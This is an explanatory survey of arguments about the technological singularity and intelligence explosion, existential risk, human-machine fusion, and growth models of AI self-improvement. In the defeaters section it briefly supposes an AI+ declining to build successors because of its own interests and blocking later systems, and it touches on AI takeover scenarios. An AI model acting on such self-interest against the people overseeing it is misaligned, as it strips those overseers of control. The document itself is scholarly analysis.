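# The technological singularity, human-machine fusion and existential risk: the arguments and the forecasts

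## Background: what the singularity, human-machine fusion and existential risk are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most versions of the idea involve artificial intelligence. In these versions, once AI systems can build better AI systems, progress could accelerate until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect that to go very well, while others fear human extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people doubt that any of this will happen.

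The topic raises several related questions. Would AI that improves AI speed up progress, or would each step get harder until progress stalled? Would progress come smoothly or in jumps? If it came fast, would catastrophe follow? Would joining human minds to machines reduce the danger? When do forecasters expect these developments, and how accurate have their forecasts been?

The answers depend on one another. Slow progress leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, which weakens the case for catastrophe. If progress is fast, brain implants can protect people only if they arrive before superintelligent AI, so views about whether implants could help depend heavily on whether the forecast is five years or fifty. Implants could also lead to superhuman intelligence themselves, which would make them a danger as well as a remedy.

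### Three claims under one word

People who talk about "the singularity" make at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calling them accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress builds on itself, and so speeds up along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and who later expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, now the idea's best-known advocate, argued in *The Law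 of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that each generation of tools helps to build the next. This makes progress exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every fixed period, rather than increasing by the same amount as in linear growth. Something with a doubling time of one year, meaning that it doubles every year, is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, so an exponential trend can look negligible for a long time before it becomes enormous.

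Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing, so the doubling time was shrinking. He estimated that the rate of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That total is a little high. It follows if each whole decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, but a rate that rises smoothly gives just under 15,000 years. A more serious problem is that progress in general, unlike computing speed, has no unit of measurement.

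Kurzweil calls the "nearly vertical" stretch of his exponential curve the Singularity. Fisher and Severini report that he places it in the mid-2040s and describes it as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil himself says that the curve never breaks. An exponential is finite at every date and has the same shape throughout, so where it looks nearly vertical depends partly on the observer's position along it.

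The event horizon is the claim that people cannot predict what will happen once they create intelligences greater than their own. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this claim in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he later listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage, preserved in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compares history after that point to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, which people cannot see through either. Part of his evidence came from his own profession. He thought science-fiction writers could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they included a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

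Vinge gave the fuller argument ten years later at a NASA symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would, in his view, begin a period as unlike the human past as humans are unlike other animals, and existing models of the world would stop working. He described four routes to such minds: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge held that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress carried very far.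 Vinge considered the arrival of something smarter than people to be the essential feature of the singularity.

People disagree about how much becomes unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the claim by saying that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue. A weak player can't predict those moves, but can still predict that Deep Blue will beat another weak player. So it is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, and most arguments about AI catastrophe rely on this.

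The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also answered the objection that a machine with merely human intelligence would be pointless because people are cheaper to make. He argued that if anyone could build that machine, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

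Good's argument depends on better designers continuing to produce better designs, with each gain large enough to support the next. It doesn't rely on a trend line or give a date. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument from explicit premises. The term "intelligence explosion" now refers to AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen within months.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others, as three made-up cases show. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years until 2060 because human engineers keep improving chips, and no machine ever contributes an idea. Forecasters could read dates off the curve, so Kurzweil would be right, but there would be no intelligence explosion and no horizon beyond which prediction fails. Or suppose progress is erratic until one laboratory builds a machine that designs its successor in a year.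 The successor does the same in a month, and the series stops at a physical limit, with a machine that carries out its owners' published plan exactly. That would be an explosion that no trend predicted, although people foresaw its result quite well. Or suppose a single machine turns out far wiser than anyone alive, but building a better one would take fifty years of factory construction. There would be no explosion, and no trend would have predicted the machine, yet nobody could guess what it would advise next.

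The modest forms of these claims support each other, as Yudkowsky says, but the bold forms tend to conflict. Predicting 2099 by extending today's chip trends past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that such a future is predictable, which contradicts the horizon claim, and that progress would continue at the old pace, which contradicts the explosion claim. The word "singularity" also has other meanings. Fisher and Severini mention a count of nine overlapping theories, and *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of AI speculation, describes the singularity as a benevolent merging of human and machine intelligence, which is close to Kurzweil's picture but far from Good's.

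### Existential catastrophe and human-machine fusion

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the risk of one. Later definitions follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, which applies the term to the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and to any drastic, permanent cut in what such life could become. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three kinds of world that such a catastrophe could lock in. One has no humans. In the other two, people are still alive, but civilisation has either collapsed and cannot recover or is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

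Existential catastrophe is defined to include more than extinction because humanity could survive other disasters that are also existential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the case of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who ever live afterwards live badly. The wide definition is harder to apply, though, because nobody living just after the takeover could be certain that it was permanent. One way to avoid this problem, which Greaves develops, is to define a catastrophe by how far an event lowers the expected value of the future, meaning the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

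Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or is replaced by beings it created, and these successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Ord takes a similar view in a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice* (2020), where he includes humanity's "rightful heirs", perhaps digital ones, in "humanity".

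Grba objects that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a sustainable and fair society that never makes major technological progress. The objection is strong against any definition that treats technological advance as part of what humanity must achieve, but weaker against Ord's dystopia, which is a world of little or no value whatever its technology. An estimate of existential risk means little unless readers know which of these outcomes the forecaster had in mind.

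Human-machine fusion means joining human minds with machines so closely that they work as one system. The proposed methods are putting implants in the brain, gradually replacing its parts, and copying a whole brain into a computer.

Writers on the singularity have discussed human-machine fusion from the start, but they have given it different roles. Good expected close partnerships between people and machines to produce the best intellectual work until ultraintelligence arrived. Vinge treated fusion as one way superhuman intelligence might arrive. Kurzweil argues that fusion will keep civilisation human, because people will become "vastly smarter" as they merge with their technology, and the machines will descend from human biology. Assessing the risk therefore involves deciding whether a merged being would count as humanity's heir or its replacement, and engineering alone cannot settle that.

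### How developers build AI, and how people measure and forecast it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the system does better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or reaching a correct answer. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a system. A developer can get a better system by using more compute or by finding a method that gets more out of the same compute. AI can help find such methods before new factories are built, which matters a good deal to the argument for a singularity.

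Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do the same. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides this process into three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, roughly the time it takes to train a new model. The chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

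Loose uses of "self-improvement" cause confusion. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists a few systems to which the term is applied. AlphaZero became superb at chess and Go by playing against itself, using a learning method that people had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman thinks that none of them comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. That is plainly right for AlphaZero but less clear for AlphaEvolve. A better training algorithm can go into the next model, though a single improvement of that kind is still far from a self-sustaining process.

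A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks wear out: once the best models get nearly everything right, the test can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research group, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to get round this by merging many benchmarks (41 of them in mid-2026) into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is then

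$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took both an old, easy test and a new, hard one serve as links, so two models can end up on the same scale without ever having taken the same test.

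Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting, from 2025. Because the scale has no natural zero, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The 20-point gap is useful mainly for comparison with other gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using it to detect sudden accelerations of the kind that automated AI research might cause. The index does not measure abilities that benchmarks don't test.

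METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability in human working time. Its staff time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then run an AI on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time each task took the humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. This does not mean it could do half of anybody's job, because real work is often messier than a task with automatic scoring.

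Forecasts are usually reported as medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. If five people expect some event in 2029, 2031, 2036, 2060 and never, the median is 2036, although one of them expects it decades later and another expects it never to happen. An average can't be computed when one answer is "never", which is one reason surveys prefer medians. A single forecaster's median is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

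### What AI can do in December 2026

The arguments in this field span sixty years, and many of the objections date from a time when machines could do very little. General-purpose AI models now write software and work as agents, carrying out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The work took as many as 10,000 agents, according to Klainerman. On October 6 the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts, including work on the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of that hypothesis found with AI followed in November. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medal winner, had predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and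 definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. He doubts that present methods can invent new concepts and expects people to supply the major new ideas in AI design for the foreseeable future.

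## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good made his case in a few sentences, so a critic could reject the conclusion without saying which step had failed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the case into premises so that opponents would have to pick one to deny. In his shorthand, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a higher bar than most definitions of superintelligence set. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

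1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, or a little later.

Chalmers chose loose time limits, since many advocates expected the process to take far less time. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

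### Human-level AI and the step beyond it

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

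The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose held that human thought does things no computer can do. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain exploits some unusual quantum process, engineers could exploit it too. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine might copy human behaviour perfectly and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. The remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain and nobody could reproduce its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't consider the matter settled.

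In 2010 he thought he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. That now looks too cautious. AI is solving famous problems in mathematics, and the current dispute is about which human abilities it still lacks. Klainerman, for example, doubts that present methods can invent new concepts.

Chalmers says premise 2 follows if people build the first human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already makes human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a person's brain is no more intelligent than that person. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve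 the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers listed it as one of several possible routes, but the leading systems of 2026 were all built with it, so the premise looks stronger than it did when he wrote.

Chalmers considers whether ability could still level off just above the human level, because humans might sit near an upper limit of intelligence or on a local peak with no easy path higher. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop so close to a limit, and that designers can jump to a distant design, while evolution has to move step by step.

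This is a good answer to the claim that nature sets a ceiling on intelligence, but progress could also plateau because of the training data. A system that learns from human writing may have little left to learn once it matches the writers. AlphaZero avoided that limit by learning from games against itself, and in mathematics a system can get similar feedback from proofs that a computer can check. A plateau is more plausible in fields where nobody can score answers automatically.

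### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is Good's claim, and Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are by some margin. If each machine can then build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin, enough steps will lead to AI++. The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

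Total growth in intelligence depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. In an example Chalmers gives, the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its designer, but even with all the gains compounded, none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who began the series.

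Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He defends the thesis briefly. He expects a 10% gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He also argues that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage over an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

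If returns do diminish, Chalmers falls back on speed. If AIs took two years to design processors twice as fast as their own, they would think twice as fast once they ran on them. The next doubling would then take one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series would fit into four years. Physical limits would end the series well before infinity, but researchers who were only slightly cleverer than people but thought a thousand times faster would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

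### Is intelligence one measurable quantity?

The argument treats intelligence as a quantity that can increase by, say, 10%. Fisher and Severini trace the opposing view to philosophers of mind such as Searle and Colin McGinn, who thought that "intelligence" and "consciousness" were too poorly theorised for anyone to build them from scratch. If they were right, extrapolations about either would have no foundation.

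Chalmers answers by restating the argument without the word. Let $G(x)$ be system $x$'s level of some ability, such as programming, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of that ability in any system that $x$ could create. Assume that people can create a system with more of the ability than they have, and let $\delta$ be the ratio between the best such system and themselves. Assume also that along the series of successors, multiplying $G$ by any factor multiplies $G'$ by at least as much. Then, with people as system 0, the $n$th system satisfies

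$$G(n) \geq \delta^n\, G(0).$$

Because $\delta$ is greater than one, the ability grows without limit as long as the assumptions hold. If large enough gains in $G$ bring gains in other abilities that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons, those abilities will rise too. David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, the hypothesis's most thorough philosophical critic, accepts this answer. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in 2025 that one could rerun the argument on a mixture of IQ tests, reasoning tasks and benchmarks. If machines far outperformed people on all of them, he said, it might not be very reassuring to hear that this wasn't intelligence.

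The restatement still requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural zero, so ratios between its scores aren't meaningful. METR's time horizon can meaningfully double, but it covers mainly software tasks.

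$G$ could also grow while the abilities that matter do not. Reed (2026) argues along these lines in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. For instance, successive AI systems could become excellent at raising benchmark scores and at little else. Chalmers's reply is that a designer doesn't need to have an ability, only to be able to create systems that have it. That helps if the designer can recognise the ability when it appears, which is much easier for proofs than for political judgement.

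### Does designing AI take more than intelligence?

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind's achievements depend on its surroundings as well as its brain. People rely on education, tools and the accumulated work of a civilisation, so in his view a cleverer brain alone would not set off an explosion. One answer is that AI systems absorb much of that accumulated work through their training data, and that many of them can run at once, working as a research community.

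Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on a related worry. He separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions a system is able and permitted to take. In his model, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ are productive. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

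$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r.$$

Every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, so one agent can outpace another by at most the ratio of their $\beta$ values. Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a $\beta$ of 0.9 and a regular one 0.1, which limits the advantage to ninefold. In his simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8-fold to 8.9-fold. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

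The ninefold limit comes from the choice of 0.1, since no agent can do more than ten times better than one that already finds the best option one time in ten. With the weakest agent in the same study, the limit is a thousandfold. The model also rules out a cleverer researcher devising a quicker test. The finding about slow tests is stronger, because a designer who has to wait for a factory or a long training run can't shorten the wait by thinking. But Luuk is arguing against a takeoff in minutes to weeks, while Chalmers allows for one that takes decades. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work can go much faster than physical experiments.

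### Defeaters, including a deliberate halt

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages, for instance of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or machines could take the next step but don't, because they don't want to or because someone stops them. Examples include a deliberate halt and an AI+ that declines to build a successor, either because its makers designed it that way or because it sees that a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

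He doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't try, since stopping would only make a foreign power more likely to build the systems first. But if the first AI+ systems don't want to build successors, they may be able to block any later system that does.

A successful halt would not refute the argument, which concerns what would happen if nobody intervened. Advocates could therefore try to explain away any failure as a defeater. Chalmers guards against this by counting only obstacles that keep a system from using an ability it already has. If AI+ systems couldn't design anything better, premise 3 would be false. He admits that resource limits are hard to classify. A laboratory with a good design but no electricity to train it could be seen as either lacking the ability or being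 prevented from using it.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. As he describes it, self-improving machines become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

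At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it would take twenty. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad takes an example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The growth must also last, which a fast start doesn't guarantee. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would be infinite by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

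Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that a claim this extraordinary starts with a low probability, so its advocates bear the burden of proof and need strong evidence that it is true, not just that it is possible. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, while in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with machines would not help, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

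His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. The fourth is that physical limits eventually constrain progress, as they have for transistors, which are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

The fifth reason is that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear improvements at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. His evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go strength is usually measured in Elo points. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in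 those odds. This is Chalmers's rescaling problem again, and neither side can settle it without saying which scale matters for designing AI.

Thorstad points out that Chalmers's case for proportionality rests on a single example, Turing. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy advances, so it can't show that the thesis holds over many rounds of self-improvement. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the example purely in terms of design ability, but then Turing's machines would have to be good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. These objections succeed, because the example makes proportionality imaginable at one moment but provides almost no evidence that it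 would last.

Bostrom's argument has more parts. He writes

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}},$$

where optimisation power is the design effort applied, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. He expects effort to rise while recalcitrance stays low. Thorstad finds three of his reasons plausible but too weak. Developers could streamline the first brain emulations, feed an AI the whole Library of Congress or buy better hardware, and none of these need lead to superintelligence. Two more, a single brilliant software insight and a switch to a more general way of reasoning, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

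To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also has to assume that improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the history of Moore's law and software. But chip companies needed about eighteen times as much research to maintain the doublings, so the same history suggests that improvement gets harder. This may be Thorstad's most damaging point, because it removes the evidence for hyperbolic growth.

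### Replies to Thorstad

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ideas can get harder to find without progress slowing down. If each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last, but also lets a developer run four times as much AI research labour, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Thorstad accepts that many models of intelligence growth already include falling research productivity. He objects that nobody has given good reason to expect research labour to grow faster than the amount of research required, which is an empirical question.

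The example assumes that more AI researchers means proportionately more research. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defends a similar assumption in the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper he wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025). He imagines copying a talented engineer named Ava. A company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, while each copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain on something new. A commenter objected that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots. Both points seem right. Copying probably works well for running many separate experiments but less well for noticing that a whole line of research is mistaken.

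On physical limits, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better architectures and training methods could make AI far more capable on existing chips, without new factories. That would remove one of Thorstad's bottlenecks but leave another, because researchers would still need computing time to test their ideas. But his own arithmetic still allows rapid progress, since a process that becomes only ten times faster fits a decade of progress into a year.

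Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad calls this backpedalling. In the 2025 interview he said that the weak version leaves out both accelerating growth and machines far more intelligent than humans, so it is a different claim that needs its own discussion.

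It does need its own discussion, but part of it is older than Thorstad allows. In 2010 Chalmers defined the singularity as an explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not growth tends to infinity, and allowed decades for the last step. A doubling every two years, which Thorstad considers too slow for an explosion, would produce a thousandfold increase in that time. His critique is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's 18-month curve than against Chalmers's conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August 2026, finds singular growth harder to achieve than recent models imply, but also describes a neglected class of growth between exponential and hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

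The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme takeoff scenarios as highly improbable, but rapid self-improvement with consequences for safety as credible. The exchange between Thorstad and his opponents supports roughly the same conclusion, since he shows that philosophical argument alone doesn't establish explosive growth and they show that it doesn't rule it out.

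### Sixty years without an explosion

A more direct objection is that no intelligence explosion has happened since Good described one in 1965. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November, counts "exactly zero instances". He writes that attempts at self-improvement level off after one or two cycles, that human researchers originated every major advance in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025, and that progress has followed smooth trends at rising cost.

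Some of this evidence was weak from the start. El Louadi's main chart shows a smooth fall in loss, a measure of prediction error, with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated the predicted loss from growth in training compute using a scaling law, so the line would look smooth whatever AI had contributed. Another chart compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The gains had to shrink because scores were by then approaching the maximum.

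Other parts of El Louadi's argument are now out of date. El Louadi described current models as narrow and wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models stopped gaining after two to four additional steps. In November 2026, an AI system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. According to the company, as quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved the result twice while working on related problems. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the final version. The claim that progress shows no acceleration is also out of date, since researchers measured a faster pace in 2026 than earlier trends implied.

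Clark concludes that the singularity is in its early stages, but he defines it as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can understand the results. A system that improves a theorem has not improved itself, so El Louadi's central observation still holds in December 2026: nobody has shown an AI system improving itself repeatedly and in an open-ended way without people directing the work.

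He infers that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near term. But Good predicted an explosion only once a machine could design machines better than people can, and for almost all of those sixty years no machine came close. That record counts against forecasters who expected such a machine sooner, including Good, who expected one by 2000, but it is very little evidence about what would happen after one arrived.

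## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

Thorstad and his critics left open whether AI research labour would grow faster than the amount of research each new improvement needs. Economists already had an equation relating the two in human research, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it.

### The growth equation

Let $A$ be some measure of AI capability, and let $\dot{A}$ be the speed at which it rises. The simplest feedback model makes that speed proportional to capability raised to a power:

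$$\dot{A} = kA^{p}.$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and the shape of the growth depends on the exponent $p$. If $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $p$ is below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If $p$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, the doubling times add up to a finite total, and $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor missing from the model must change the growth by that date.

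The exponent combines several effects, which the economist Charles Jones separated in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.74 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of $A$ falls by about a third each time $A$ doubles.

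With a fixed workforce, any positive $\beta$ makes growth slow down. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by pointing out that the population, and with it the supply of researchers, kept growing. AI could supply researchers much faster. Suppose $A$ measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute $C$, then $L = CA$, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

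$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a percentage growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. As capability rises, this rate rises if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. Each time $A$ doubles, the extra labour speeds research up by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, while harder problems slow it down by a factor of $2^{\beta}$.

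Papers define "r" differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* defines it as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles, which amounts to the same ratio. Growth is singular under either convention when r exceeds 1, but the same value above 1 can mean quite different speeds.

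If $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.33. Each doubling takes $2^{-0.2}$, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 years in total. Swapping the two values makes each doubling take about 15% longer than the last.

| Values | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to grow about a million-fold | Infinite after |
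|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.8$, $\beta=0.6$ | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| $\lambda=\beta$ | same length | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| $\lambda=0.6$, $\beta=0.8$ | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | 101 years | never |

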